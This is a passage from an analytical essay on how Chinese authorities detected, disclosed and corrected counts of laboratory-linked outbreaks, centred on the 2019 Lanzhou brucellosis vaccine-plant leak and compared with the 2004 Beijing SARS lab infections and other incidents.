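It is less clear when the plant's managers knew. Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) states that the company "initially covered up the leak", but neither this article nor Caixin's earlier one says what the managers knew or when. Covering up a leak requires knowing about it, but a vaccine workshop can run on expired disinfectant without anyone noticing. There is no evidence of suspicion before 7 December, and the evidence for that date does not show who was suspicious.

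### Reassurance in the notice

The notice of 26 December named the plant, the failure that caused the leak, and the dates. It reported confirmed antibodies in 181 people, based on 671 samples from the institute's students and staff. Only one of the 181 had symptoms. At Lanzhou University, another 22 people had tested positive in 3,365 tests. Officials promised to publish updates.

They were much less careful about how far the harm extended. In a Q&A attached to the notice, they predicted that testing would not find large numbers of seropositive people around the plant, because the aerosol could travel only a short distance and the dose was low. They had published no test results from residents. But the institute was a short distance from the plant, and more than a quarter of the samples taken there were positive. Even a low dose of this microbe may be enough to infect someone. *A systematic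 analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* gives the infectious dose through the air as only 10 to 100 organisms, although a weakened vaccine strain may need more.

Officials also wrote that a small dose of the vaccine strain would disappear from the body within three to six months without harming health. They said that people without symptoms needed no treatment, and that the few with mild symptoms would recover well with treatment. When asked about infertility, they replied that people who had antibodies because of the vaccine strain were not brucellosis patients.

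Under that statement, nobody in the group counted as a patient, even though most of them had not yet seen a doctor. It also conflicted with how Heilongjiang had classified its 13 seropositive students two weeks earlier. Those students were exposed at the same institute in the same month, and Heilongjiang counted one as a confirmed case of brucellosis, two as suspected cases and ten as infected without symptoms.

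### The unpublished results

Under the notice, people around the plant could have free tests and treatment, and many went. One hospital, Lanzhou No. 2, tested 1,274 samples between 28 December and 1 January. About 1,000 people went to the city's 11 designated institutions on New Year's Day. Gao Hong got her positive result on 5 January, and her husband and son tested positive too. A cleaner in the neighbourhood said that six of her 23 colleagues had antibodies and that others had not taken the test.

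Caixin learned that by the end of February about 20,000 people had taken the test and more than 3,000 had confirmed antibodies. Those with antibodies included 213 people from the institute, eight from the plant, more than 2,500 residents of nearby neighbourhoods and more than 150 people from further away. The figure for the plant seems surprisingly low, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many workers took the test. The authorities published none of these results.

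The COVID-19 epidemic explains only part of the authorities' silence. It reached crisis point in China in January 2020 and occupied health officials in every province. Hospitals became harder to reach, and some residents stayed away from them for fear of infection. But the authorities had already done the testing and counting, and publishing a total takes little effort. People close to the local authorities told Caixin that the city government drew up an internal report on compensation in March. If so, officials were discussing how much to pay the victims half a year before they published the number of victims.

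In July the neighbourhoods began asking people who had tested positive to come back for another test. None of the residents had received the new results when Caixin published its article on 14 September.

### Patients without a diagnosis

Caixin's reporters interviewed 40 residents who had tested positive. Nearly half still had symptoms a year after the leak, but only two had an official diagnosis of brucellosis. These 40 were not a random sample, and people who are ill have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the true share with lasting symptoms could be much lower than half. Some would have had aching joints without the leak. Even so, their accounts are hard to reconcile with a notice that reported one person with symptoms among 181.

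Doctors also disagreed about how severe the residents' symptoms were. Mao Xiaorong, an infectious disease specialist who took part in the government's consultations, said that the residents she had examined had mild symptoms and that some of them were overreacting, but that she could not speak for all patients. A doctor at Lanzhou No. 2 Hospital said the hospital had admitted about 100 residents in late December, all with relatively severe symptoms. The hospital recorded them as infected with *Brucella*, based on their antibodies, but did not diagnose brucellosis.

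Under the 2019 national standard, a diagnosis of brucellosis requires a history of exposure, symptoms and laboratory evidence. A resident who lived beside the plant, had months of fever and tested positive would seem to meet all three requirements. Yet patients told Caixin that doctors were reluctant to diagnose the disease and that most prescribed only painkillers. Caixin's interviews do not establish why. No one has produced an order telling doctors to avoid the diagnosis. The official position that these people were not patients would have been enough to deter a cautious doctor, and in early 2020 many doctors had no time for a lengthy diagnosis.

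The missing diagnoses did harm by delaying treatment. Several infectious disease doctors told Caixin that brucellosis is very likely curable if treated within six months of infection, but that later treatment may not undo the damage. For someone infected in August 2019, those six months ended in February 2020. Gao Hong received her diagnosis in early March, two months after her positive test, and her doctor told her the disease had become chronic. By July she had difficulty walking without help.

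The lack of diagnoses also kept the outbreak out of the disease statistics. Heilongjiang's disease control centre had noticed the six students there only because a hospital diagnosed them and entered them in the national reporting system. A patient in Lanzhou who was prescribed painkillers without a diagnosis would not have appeared in that system.

People who wanted antibiotics without a diagnosis had to sign a form accepting the risk of side effects. "The plant poisoned us, and we have to take responsibility for risks of medication," one resident told Caixin. Another woman had tested positive in January, when she was two months pregnant. She said that doctors had warned her of the risks of having the baby, and that she had since had an abortion. Some students at the institute kept quiet because a recorded diagnosis could have ended their careers. Industry rules bar people from veterinary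 and livestock jobs if they have a history of diseases caught from animals.

### From 3,245 to 10,528

On 15 September, the day after Caixin's article, the city's health commission announced that 3,245 people were confirmed seropositive. The National Health Commission's *Lanzhou provides compensation, treatment to brucella patients* (2020) repeated the figure on its English website. According to Sixth Tone's *Over 3,200 People Test Positive for Brucellosis in Gansu, Officials Say* (2020), the city had tested 21,847 people, and 4,646 were positive on a first test.

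These numbers are barely larger than the February figures Caixin had obtained. The city had added fewer than 2,000 people to its count of those tested in more than six months, then added nearly 34,000 in the seven weeks after the article. The city might have been planning an announcement anyway, since it had begun retesting in July, but it is hard to believe that the article had no influence on the date or scale of what followed.

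| Counted up to | First made public | People tested | Seropositive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2019 | 26 December 2019, by officials | 671 samples (institute only) | 181 | 27% |
| End of February 2020 | 14 September 2020, by Caixin | about 20,000 | over 3,000 | about 15% |
| 14 September 2020 | 15 September 2020, by the city | 21,847 | 3,245 | 14.9% |
| 5 November 2020 | 5 November 2020, by the city | 55,725 | 6,620 | 11.9% |
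| 30 November 2020 | 3 December 2020, by the city | 68,571 | 10,528 | 15.4% |

Less than four weeks after the November figure, the count had risen by 3,908, more than a third of the eventual total. The November figure had looked close to final because China Daily's *6,620 brucella cases confirmed in NW China, compensation allocated* (2020) reported that the city had tested 97.5 per cent of the population in the Yanchang Road subdistrict around the plant.

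The share of people testing positive was unusually high in the last round. Subtracting each cumulative count from the next shows that the city tested 33,878 more people between mid-September and 5 November and found antibodies in 3,375, or 10 per cent. Between 5 and 30 November it tested 12,846 more and found antibodies in 3,908, or 30 per cent. The overall share was 15 per cent.

The city said it had widened the testing to include workers, temporary residents and people who had once lived or worked in the subdistrict. The numbers support part of this explanation. If 55,725 people were 97.5 per cent of the subdistrict's population, only about 1,400 residents remained to be tested. The other 11,000 or so in the last round must have come from outside that population. This explains who the extra people were but not why they were three times as likely to have antibodies. One plausible reason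 is that a list of residents in autumn 2020 includes people who moved in after the leak but leaves out a builder or shop assistant who spent August 2019 there and then left. Compensation agreements had also begun in October, so former residents who suspected they had been exposed had a new reason to come back for a test.

The figure of 30 per cent may also be too high. China Animal Husbandry Industry (中牧股份) gave the final count in a stock-exchange notice, *关于兰州布鲁氏菌抗体阳性事件补偿赔偿工作进展情况的公告* (2020). The city had carried out 79,357 tests on 68,571 people, with 10,786 repeats. People who first tested negative, or whose first result was still unconfirmed on 5 November, and who were later confirmed positive would raise the number of positives but not the number of people tested. If this applied to 1,000 of the 3,908 additional positives, the share among those newly tested would drop to about 23 per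 cent. That would still be high, but saying more would require a breakdown by group and date.

### What the count measures

Some of the 10,528 people did not get their antibodies from the leak, because Gansu has many sheep and some brucellosis every year. The results from Lanzhou University, where 0.65 per cent of tests were positive, give a rough baseline. At that rate, about 450 of the 68,571 people would have had antibodies without a leak. In 2018, officials had also found antibodies in 2.24 per cent of people in the district's high-risk groups, mainly those who raise or slaughter livestock. Even if everyone tested had antibodies at this higher rate, it would account for only about 1,540 of the positives. The leak is by far the best explanation for the remaining 9,000 or so.

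In December 2019, officials used the same high-risk figure to argue that the university's results were normal. The comparison was weak because students do not usually do high-risk work, such as slaughterhouse jobs, but this makes little difference to the total.

The count could also be too low. Officials said that antibodies to the vaccine strain begin to decline after three to six months and last longer in some people than in others. The city tested most people in the autumn of 2020, more than a year after the release. By then, some people exposed in August 2019 would no longer have had enough antibodies to test positive. Mass testing in January 2020 would have given a more accurate count, and it could have started with the residents who were then queuing at hospitals.

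Counting only confirmed cases also gives a lower number. Of the 4,646 people with a positive first test in September, the provincial disease control centre had confirmed 3,245, leaving 1,401 unconfirmed. Fuchs (2020), in *Brucellosis outbreak in China*, describes about 1,400 "suspected cases" in addition to the confirmed ones, probably the same 1,401 people.

None of the counts measures how many people fell ill. Officials said in December 2020 that more than 1,600 patients had received free treatment at four hospitals, about 15 per cent of everyone with antibodies. The first notice had reported only one person with symptoms. The treatment figure is still an uncertain guide to illness, because some people with symptoms never got treatment and others may have been treated as a precaution. *Brucellosis outbreak infects thousands in China*, a Reuters report published by BusinessLIVE, gives 44,036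 cases for the whole of China in 2019. That number covers reported cases of the disease, so it isn't comparable with the Lanzhou total.

### The strain

The plant had approval to make two live brucellosis vaccines, A19 for cattle and S2 mainly for sheep and goats. The notice of 26 December identified the bacteria only as "vaccine strain". Dhawan and colleagues write that A19 escaped. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* lists the leak under S2 in its table of infections, but its text names both vaccines and says that no one had published which was responsible. Several of its authors worked at China CDC, so they were better placed than most researchers to find out.

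The text is safer to rely on. Identifying either strain with confidence would require bacteria or genetic material from a patient or the plant's surroundings, and neither article presents any. The government later withdrew approval for both vaccines, but that doesn't settle which strain leaked, because the plant made them in the same workshop.

The uncertainty matters to the patients because officials reassured them that "the vaccine strain" was mild. How likely people are to fall ill, and for how long, depends on the strain and how much of it they inhale. Without a published identification, doctors elsewhere could not compare the Lanzhou patients with people who had caught A19 or S2 in other accidents.

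### Whether it spread for a year

Dhawan and colleagues call the leak the largest and longest outbreak of laboratory origin on record, and write that transmission continued for at least 12 months after the plant lost its licence. *Brucellosis Outbreak in China, 2019* (Lina, Kunasekaran and Moa, 2021) describes "community transmission" after the first infections at the institute. A reader could easily conclude that Lanzhou residents were infecting one another through 2020.

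There is no good evidence that residents infected each other. Caixin, which criticized the authorities on almost everything else, found none. According to Fuchs, spread between people is extremely rare and has occurred almost exclusively from breastfeeding mothers to their babies, with a few cases through transfusions, transplants or sex. Thousands of residents could not have caught brucellosis in those ways. The investigators described a single exposure over a short period.

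It was the testing that continued for a year, so a person who inhaled the bacteria in August 2019 but first had a blood test in November 2020 was counted on the later date. Lina and colleagues may have meant only that people in the community were also infected. That is true, but "transmission" is a misleading word for it.

One of Caixin's interviews raises a doubt about the official dates. A man it calls Liu Ming bought a flat in Lanzhou in 2017 but did not move in until October 2019, almost two months after the release supposedly ended. His back began to hurt in November, and he tested positive in January. He might have visited the flat in August to get it ready, or caught *Brucella* from food or somewhere else. Bacteria may also have lingered around the plant, or the release may have gone on for longer than officials said, since the workshop kept running until December. One case isn't enough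 to tell which explanation is right, and finding out would require dating the infections of other people who arrived after 20 August.

The Lanzhou leak is probably the largest acknowledged leak by number of people with antibodies, but it may not be the largest overall. Dhawan and colleagues themselves describe a 1995 epidemic in Venezuela and Colombia, with at least 100,000 human cases, that many investigators traced to a laboratory. The evidence for that origin is genetic and some researchers have since questioned it, whereas the Chinese authorities acknowledged the Lanzhou leak.

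### The licence and the company's investors

On 15 January 2020 the agriculture ministry withdrew the plant's approvals for both brucellosis vaccines. It also cancelled approvals for seven other products from the same workshop, according to *蘭州廠的相關獸用疫苗產品批准文號被註銷及撤銷* (2020), a summary of the company's filing by the financial news service 格隆匯. The workshop stayed closed, but the rest of the plant continued to make vaccines. Dhawan and colleagues write that the factory's manufacturing licence "was revoked immediately", which overstates both the speed and the extent of the penalty. The company apologised in February, and by November the authorities had held eight people accountable, according to a Chinese newspaper report that Fuchs cites. Her article does not identify them or describe their punishments.

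The company had a duty to tell its shareholders about events that could affect them, but this did not bring out the news before the health authorities announced it. 中牧股份's *关于兰州布鲁氏菌抗体阳性事件补偿赔偿工作进展情况的公告* (2020), filed on 6 November 2020, lists the company's earlier announcements about the affair. The first is dated 27 December 2019, the day after the official notice, and its title describes it as an explanation of that notice. Two more followed in mid-January, about the workshop and the withdrawn approvals. The next came on 16 September 2020, again the day after an official notice. The filing lists no announcements from the eight months in between, when the authorities held more than 3,000 positive results.

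The company was telling investors about other matters. On 9 December 2019, two days after the workshop stopped, its board approved a plan to issue up to 1 billion yuan of bonds, according to 中牧股份's *中牧实业股份有限公司第七届董事会2019年第十次临时会议决议公告* (2019). No source connects the bonds with the leak, and the board may not have known the cause yet. Still, anyone considering lending to the company that week would have wanted to know that a workshop had closed during an investigation into infections next door.

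In 2018 the workshop's nine products had brought in 9.2 million yuan, only 1.6 per cent of the plant's revenue, and had made a gross loss, so the company could have argued that the closure was too small to report. But once investors knew the reason for it, the shares fell by almost 9 per cent on the morning of 27 December, reducing the company's market value to 9.65 billion yuan, according to 格隆匯's *中牧股份大跌近9% 旗下疫苗廠排放不達標導致蘭州布病事件*. This was a paper loss of more than 900 million yuan, over ten times what the company later agreed to pay the victims. The comparison is rough, because share prices fall for many reasons and can recover, but it shows that managers who feared bad news had more to lose from its publication than from the compensation.

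### Compensation

In September 2020, the company promised to start paying compensation in October. By the end of October it had set aside 35 million yuan, based on test results up to 10 October. A week later, it expected to need about 15 million more because 6,620 people had tested positive. By December the total was 80 million yuan, or about $12.2 million.

So far 3,244 people had signed compensation agreements totaling 24.17 million yuan, or about 7,450 yuan each. Almost the same number of positives had been announced in September, which suggests that most of those who had signed came from that earlier group, although the company did not confirm this. In 2011, an agricultural university in Heilongjiang had offered roughly eight times as much, around 61,000 yuan, to each student infected by its laboratory goats. The cases are not fully comparable, because those students had diagnoses and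 many people in Lanzhou had only a positive test, but the difference in payments helps explain why some residents complained that theirs were too low.

The company improved the terms in a supplementary agreement in November. The plant took responsibility for residents' health care for life and promised further payment for any later symptoms, disability or death found to result from the leak. Residents told Caixin they worried about how anyone would determine that. Their worry was justified, because a positive antibody test can't prove what caused back pain five years later, and most of the people who would have to make such a claim weren't diagnosed in the months when diagnosis would have been easiest.

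Students at the institute had considered going to court. A lawyer told them it would be a hard fight for little money, according to Caixin.

Research published since then has added little about the patients. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* noted in 2022 that some residents faced chronic illness and that the details of their condition remained unpublished. In 2026, Dhawan and colleagues still found too little official data to judge the full extent of the outbreak. They mention a study of 96 people who had developed antibodies without symptoms, but it did not report how many people its researchers had tested or what happened to them afterwards. Officials have reported no deaths. No published follow-up shows how many of the thousands who tested positive recovered within six months, as the notice of December 2019 had promised.

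## Where the delay arose in each case

In Beijing, 28 days passed between the student's first fever on 25 March 2004 and the ministry's notice to WHO on 22 April. All but one of those days passed before the first positive antibody test. In Lanzhou, 128 days passed between the end of the release and the notice that named the vaccine plant, and another 264 days passed before an official count included residents.

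The table splits these periods into detection, disclosure and correction delays. Most of the Beijing dates come from Liang and colleagues, and the Lanzhou dates up to December 2019 come mainly from the official notice that Huanqiu reprinted. Most of the delays have more than one reasonable start or end, so the table includes alternatives.

| Delay | Case | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
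| Detection | Beijing | 25 March 2004, student's first symptoms | 21 April, nurse's positive test | 27 |
| Detection | Beijing | About 8 February 2004, first two researchers ill | 21 April, nurse's positive test | About 73 |
| Detection | Lanzhou | 20 August 2019, release ends | 28 November, first two students positive | 100 |
| Detection | Lanzhou | 24 July 2019, release begins | 28 November, first two students positive | 127 |
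| Disclosure | Beijing | 21 April 2004, hospital's report | 22 April, ministry tells WHO and the public | 1 |
| Disclosure | Beijing | 19 April 2004, doctors suspect SARS | 22 April, ministry tells WHO and the public | 3 |
| Disclosure | Lanzhou | 28 November 2019, first two students positive | 26 December, officials name the plant | 28 |
| Disclosure | Lanzhou | 28 November 2019, first two students positive | 6 December, institute and city announce infections | 8 |
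| Correction | Beijing | 21 May 2004 at the latest, tests show two more cases | 1 July, ministry's findings | 41 or more |
| Correction | Lanzhou | 29 February 2020, over 3,000 people positive | 15 September, city publishes 3,245 | 199 |
| Correction | Lanzhou | 31 March 2020, end of the month of the internal compensation report | 15 September, city publishes 3,245 | 168 |

### How the choice of dates changes the figures

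In Beijing, detection took up almost all of the wait for the first announcement, whichever start date is used. The public waited about 74 days (nearly 11 weeks) after the February illnesses, and all but one of those days came before the nurse's test. The virus must have escaped slightly earlier. *People's Daily*, as quoted by Chinascope, reported that a researcher had repeatedly carried the treated virus out of the level 3 laboratory after the Spring Festival, which fell in late January. Counting from then, detection would have taken about 12 weeks.

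The official count in Beijing then omitted two infections for at least 41 days. *Caijing* reported the two February infections on 21 May, so investigators had test results by then, but the ministry acknowledged them only on 1 July. Officials may have been waiting for a second test, since the WHO statement in Infection Control Today refers to "recent" results from a national reference laboratory. Both patients had long since recovered, so the delay did the public little harm.

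The length of the delay in Lanzhou depends on what counts as disclosure. A Lanzhou hospital reported four suspected cases on 2 December (Xinhua, 2019). On the afternoon of 6 December, the veterinary institute announced that four students were infected and another 61 people had antibodies, according to Caixin's *Brucellosis Outbreak Reported in Northwest China Veterinary Institute* (2019). The city's health commission gave the total of 65 that night. The delay between a hospital's report and the first public announcement was therefore four days in Lanzhou and one in Beijing, which is not a large difference.

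The announcement on 6 December concerned an outbreak among laboratory staff, but the people living around the plant needed to know about a leak. According to Caixin's *Fear of Brucellosis Outbreak Drains Holiday Cheer in Lanzhou* (2020), one resident, whose housing complex was less than 100 metres from the plant's front door, said that a notice offering free tests went up on its gate on 27 December. That was 129 days after the release ended. For these residents, 28 days is a better measure of the disclosure delay than eight.

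Some of the 28 days of disclosure delay could instead count as detection delay, because investigators still had to find the source. If recognition means suspecting the plant, the earliest evidence of it dates from 7 December, when the vaccine workshop stopped production. The 128-day total would then consist of 109 days of detection delay and 19 days of disclosure delay.

The 199-day correction delay is less well supported than the other figures, because the February count comes from Caixin, which did not name its source. The official record alone would suggest that officials published the city's figure of 3,245 within a day, since it covered results up to 14 September and the National Health Commission dates the announcement to the 15th. The longer delay is known only because somebody gave journalists the earlier count.

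The official figures were also much further off in Lanzhou than in Beijing. Before the corrections, they left out two of the eleven people infected in Beijing. In Lanzhou they counted 203 people at the institute and the university, when the true number was already about fifteen times as high. So nearly all the delay that mattered to public health in Beijing came before anyone recognised SARS, while in Lanzhou there was a substantial delay at every stage.

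### Failure to notice and concealment

This comparison assumes that nobody knew about either leak before the first positive tests. If someone at the virology institute recognised SARS in February, most of the 74 days were a disclosure delay. The same applies to Lanzhou if the plant's managers knew in August that live bacteria were escaping.

A delay can come from concealment, where someone knows about a leak or how many people it harmed and withholds that information, or from a failure to notice, where the signs are there but nobody has connected them. The public hears nothing in either case, so the two can look identical from outside. Some conduct falls between them, as when a manager avoids ordering a test because the result might be awkward.

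For Beijing, the evidence before 21 April points to a failure to notice. Zhang (2004), in *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*, reports that the ministry attributed the outbreak to negligence and that China CDC's officials did not notice the student's illness. The ministry's finding is not strong evidence on its own, because China CDC answered to the ministry and negligence is less embarrassing than a cover-up.

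The behaviour of the people closest to the student is more convincing. Her mother, a physician, probably would not have travelled with her by train if she had suspected SARS. Doctors at several hospitals, who had no laboratory to protect, also missed the disease. After the outbreak, WHO advised taking a detailed occupational history from patients and asking whether their close contacts were ill. Both steps would have helped with the nurse, who had just looked after a sick researcher.

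The 100 days before the first positive tests in Lanzhou look similar, since doctors missed the disease there too and nobody has shown that the plant knew about the expired disinfectant. Doctors treating the shopkeeper whom Caixin interviewed would have needed to ask where she lived and to know that there was a *Brucella* workshop nearby, because an occupational history would not have helped.

The evidence for December is mixed. According to China Services Info's *Better biosafety oversight planned after outbreak*, Gansu's health commission published a notice urging laboratory workers to protect themselves better from infections at work, apparently on 11 December, four days after the workshop stopped. The commission may not have known about the workshop, or it may have kept to the laboratory explanation until the experts had finished. The notice of 26 December records that the province's party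 secretary and governor had repeatedly issued instructions about the outbreak, and that two vice-governors led the response. The province's leaders therefore knew about the infections, but the notice does not record when any of them first heard about the plant.

The argument that officials concealed information is strongest for the number of infected residents. The authorities had promised updates and were apparently discussing compensation by March, but the city did not publish a total until the day after Caixin's article. Apple Daily's *More than 3,200 revealed to have contracted brucellosis in Gansu* (2020) presented the city's announcement as a response to allegations of a cover-up. Further checking of the results, which officials could give as a reason for the delay, would have changed the total little. Caixin's figure for February was already a count of confirmed positives, and the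 confirmed total rose by fewer than 245 between then and mid-September.

Even here, the evidence shows only that officials withheld the number. No published document contains an order to keep quiet, and many residents knew their own results from January. Perhaps senior officials decided against publication, or perhaps each office waited for another to approve it. Either way, residents had no official figure to compare with the prediction that few of them would test positive.

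### Why Beijing announced its outbreak faster

Because SARS spreads between people, it was difficult to keep secret once doctors had recognised it. Officials can't trace and isolate hundreds of people without telling them why. On the day the ministry informed WHO, Chinese news reports already mentioned 171 contacts under observation, five of them with a fever, according to CIDRAP. In Lanzhou, the health commission described the risk of spread between people as minimal, so it had no need to quarantine anyone. But the need to trace contacts evidently doesn't deter all officials from secrecy. Beijing's city government hid its SARS figures for weeks in 2003, when the disease was spreading far more widely.

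Deaths explain less of the difference in delay between the cases. The death of the student's mother raised the alarm in Hefei, and no one is known to have died in Lanzhou. But the doctors in Beijing began to suspect SARS from the X-ray of the nurse, who survived, so they would probably have identified the outbreak by 21 April even if the mother had lived. The authorities were also not open at the start of the 2003 epidemic, although it killed hundreds of people.

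The memory of 2003 better explains the change between the two SARS outbreaks. The punishments and new reporting rules of that year were recent, and CIDRAP notes that until spring 2004 local health offices had to file daily SARS reports even when they had no cases. A hospital official with a positive SARS test in April 2004 therefore knew how to report it and what had happened to people who had kept quiet. These measures did little to help detect cases, because doctors who did not suspect SARS had nothing to report.

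WHO's involvement may also have mattered. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that China's initial lack of cooperation had delayed WHO's response to SARS in 2003. WHO's investigators arrived too late to explain the ministry's speed a year later, but the ministry may have expected WHO to find out anyway. The investigators probably had more influence on the correction, since WHO's July statement described the February illnesses more clearly than the ministry's findings did. The official notice on Lanzhou mentions only Chinese experts. WHO had less reason to send a team there, because brucellosis was not going to spread to another country from person to person.

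The difference seems to depend more on who was responsible for the leak than on distance from Beijing. A national ministry and foreign journalists were close to one leak, while a provincial government was in charge of the other. But the capital's own government hid the figures in 2003, and other provinces could be quick to disclose. Heilongjiang published its findings three days after noticing its first cases of brucellosis, according to the notice on FluTrackers. It had no plant or institute to defend in this case, and the outbreak in Lanzhou was already in the news, so it had little to lose by being open.

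Ownership is harder to dismiss as a cause of the delay. The health ministry could close the virology institute and remove its managers, whereas the Lanzhou plant belonged to a listed company that had to consider its share price and the cost of compensation. The veterinary institute next door, a public body, announced the infections on 6 December, when it appeared to be the source. The company made its first announcement about the outbreak three weeks later, after officials had named the plant.

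This contrast fits the idea that companies are slower to disclose, but the institute's own students were getting tested and rumours were spreading online. As far as anyone knows, the company faced no comparable pressure from inside. Ownership also doesn't directly explain the delay in correcting the count, because the authorities controlled it. Officials may have wanted to protect the company, but they also had their own reason to hold back the number, which contradicted what they had told residents.

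### Why the Lanzhou count stayed unpublished

COVID-19 could explain why testing slowed down and why officials gave brucellosis little attention that spring, but it cannot explain the 100 days before the first positive tests or the 28 days that followed, because both periods ended before it became a crisis. The emergency also did not last until September. A photograph in Caixin's article shows people crowding the banks of the Yellow River in Lanzhou one evening in May. Even if the epidemic explained the whole delay up to the end of May, another 107 days passed before the city published its count.

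Officials published new figures quickly before the residents' results came in. The city's disease control centre raised the number of infections from 65 to 96 on 7 December, a day after the first announcement, according to China Daily's *Briefly* (2019). At that point the outbreak appeared to involve one institute and its laboratories. The regular updates ended once officials had blamed the plant and residents had started to take the test. The epidemic arrived within weeks, so the timing alone can't show whether the epidemic or these developments stopped the updates.

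Changes in press freedom between 2004 and 2019 might also have lengthened the delay, but these cases provide little evidence that they did. Chinese journalists already faced pressure at the time of the first outbreak. Bandurski, of the China Media Project, writes that the newsmagazine *Lifeweek* infuriated censors in 2003 with a feature on Jiang Yanyong, the military doctor who exposed the SARS cover-up. In both 2004 and 2020, a Chinese magazine or news site published the missing cases before the authorities did. *Caijing* did so within weeks of the tests, whereas Caixin's article appeared 198 days after the end of February. Tighter censorship could explain the longer wait, but so could the work of covering COVID-19 or the time needed to interview 40 residents.

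Officials responded faster to Caixin's article than to *Caijing*'s earlier one. The ministry took 41 days to acknowledge the cases that *Caijing* had reported, while Lanzhou published a total one day after Caixin's article. Journalists may have found it harder to publish by 2020, but the official reactions do not fit a simple decline in the influence of the press.

### Explanations that the two cases cannot separate

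The Beijing outbreak spread between people, caused a death, drew WHO's attention and came when a recent epidemic was still remembered. None of this was true in Lanzhou, where a provincial government was in charge and a company was at fault. With only two cases, any of these differences could explain Beijing's faster announcement, and several probably contributed.

Comparing the 2004 outbreak with the 2003 epidemic helps a little because both involved the same disease and city. The 2003 epidemic shows that even spread and deaths are not enough to make officials open about an outbreak. But between the two outbreaks the government punished officials, issued new rules and began working more closely with WHO, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes made the difference. The 2004 outbreak was also much smaller, and officials could expect to control it within weeks, which made it less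 frightening to announce.

The disease and the type of owner are the hardest explanations to separate. Officials in Lanzhou may have been slow because brucellosis does not spread between people, or because a company stood to lose money. A brucellosis outbreak at a public university or institute would be a better test, because the disease would be the same but there would be no shareholders. If the disease was the reason for the delay, the public institution would be slow too.

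## Other leaks in China and abroad

In December 2010, students at Northeast Agricultural University in Harbin dissected goats that carried *Brucella*. The university took nearly six months to disclose the resulting outbreak. Because the university is public and has no shareholders, its delay suggests that a company's financial interests don't fully explain the slow announcement in Lanzhou.

### Infected goats at a public university

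The fullest account is Xinhua's *病山羊未经检验躺上实验台 28人感染病菌* (2011). Staff bought four goats from a farm in Harbin without asking for a quarantine certificate, and nobody checked the animals before five classes used them. The university later counted 110 students, four teachers and two technicians as at high risk. Students recalled that one teacher began without gloves and that there was no disinfectant to wash their hands with afterwards. Twenty-seven students and a teacher caught brucellosis. These were laboratory-acquired infections, not a leak, because the bacteria came in with the goats.

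Some students fell ill over the winter holiday. *Dean, secretary deposed after group infection* (Lu, 2011) describes one who had a high fever and joint pain in January. A doctor told another, who had a fever and a painful leg, that it was arthritis. A student with a fever and a sore knee got the first positive test on 14 March, after changing hospitals. Another student then heard about the infections, remembered the goats and asked for a test. Hospital tests and worried students therefore revealed the outbreak, much as they later did at the Lanzhou institute.

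Doctors had diagnosed all 28 people by the end of May. The university arranged their treatment and dismissed the dean and the party secretary of its veterinary school. *Infected students in payout wrangle* (Cang and Zhou, 2011) reports that 17 students had signed compensation agreements with the university by 5 September, while ten others were refusing the 61,000 yuan offered and asking for 340,000 each.

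Lu writes that *China Youth Daily*, a national newspaper, reported the outbreak on Saturday 3 September. *东北农大就28名师生感染布鲁氏菌病事件致歉* (Liu and Cao, 2011) reports that the university held a press conference two days later, apologised and accepted full legal responsibility. The press conference came 175 days after the first positive test. None of these articles explains how the newspaper found out, but students in a dispute over money had an obvious reason to talk to a reporter.

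A public institution therefore took much longer to announce its outbreak than officials in Lanzhou took to name the plant, which they did 28 days after the first positive tests. This weakens the idea that a long delay requires private shareholders or a share price. It fits better with the other explanation, that an organisation can treat brucellosis patients without alerting anyone else because they hardly ever infect other people. But the university also had compensation to pay and a reputation to protect, so its motives were fairly similar to a company's.

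The disease can't be the whole explanation either, since Heilongjiang's health officials published their brucellosis findings within three days in 2019. Those infections came from another province, while the 2011 infections came from one of Heilongjiang's own universities. The university and the health officials are separate organisations, and no published account shows what the officials knew in 2011. Still, the contrast suggests that organisations announce an outbreak more readily when somebody else caused it.

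### Infections that first appeared in journals

Three later Chinese incidents reached the public mainly through scientific journals. In one, 51 of 206 animal health workers became seropositive after vaccinating sheep in Tianzhu county, Gansu, in November and December 2016. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* takes the case from a 2018 article in a Chinese journal, *Disease Surveillance*, so specialists could read about it more than a year after the vaccinations. Its summary does not record who first noticed the infections. Dhawan and colleagues call this outbreak similar to the Lanzhou leak, but these workers caught the vaccine strain in the field, not from a laboratory or plant leak.

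A company in Chongqing, in south-west China, is a closer match to the Lanzhou plant. It made the same two live vaccines, S2 and A19. According to Vives-Soto and colleagues, a later genetic test found the A19 strain in samples from Lanzhou patients. On 16 December 2020, Chongqing's disease control centre heard that routine health checks of 23 employees had found 15 with antibodies. Zhou and colleagues, who work for the centre and other local institutions, report that its investigators tested all 140 employees and found antibodies in 61, none of whom had symptoms. In busy months the company had sent drivers, cleaners and managers to help on the production line, and some packed vaccine without masks or gloves. The only employees who had never helped with production were the four in the animal laboratory, and all four tested negative.

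The investigators also found *Brucella* genetic material in 59 of 67 samples from the production areas and in 2 of 12 from outside them. They judged the risk to neighbours to be fairly low because the company filtered its exhaust air and sterilised its waste water with steam. They searched local hospital records for more patients but describe no blood tests of people living nearby.

Zhou and colleagues credit "timely detection" with keeping the outbreak inside the company, but their own figures make this hard to accept. The company started producing the vaccines in 2015, and from then to 2020 its yearly checks on high-risk staff gave 101 positive results in 160 tests. At least 86 of these came before December 2020, even if the total includes the 15 from that month. Some must be repeat tests on the same people, and antibodies without illness may have seemed normal in a vaccine factory. Still,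 the company had evidence for years that its staff were breathing in or touching live bacteria, and there is no sign that it told the disease control centre before December 2020. Lanzhou had published its final count less than two weeks before the company's case reached the centre. That news may have made positive tests harder to treat as routine, but this is only a guess.

The article about Chongqing appeared on 26 October 2022, 679 days after the centre received the report. Unless an earlier local notice went unnoticed, this article was the first public disclosure. It does not name the company, so neighbours could not have learned from it which factory was involved.

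In the third incident, a 53-year-old vet at a primate research institute in Beijing caught monkey B virus and died. The virus is common in macaques and rarely makes them ill, but it kills most of the few people known to have caught it. The vet dissected two dead monkeys in early March 2021, felt sick about a month later and went to several hospitals. Doctors sampled the fluid around his brain and spinal cord on 17 April. Genetic sequencing suggested a virus from the same family as monkey B virus, and a national laboratory then confirmed that it was monkey B virus. He died on 27 May. Global Times' *China first human infection case with Monkey B Virus dies* (2021) reported the case on 17 July, the day the journal *China CDC Weekly* revealed it.

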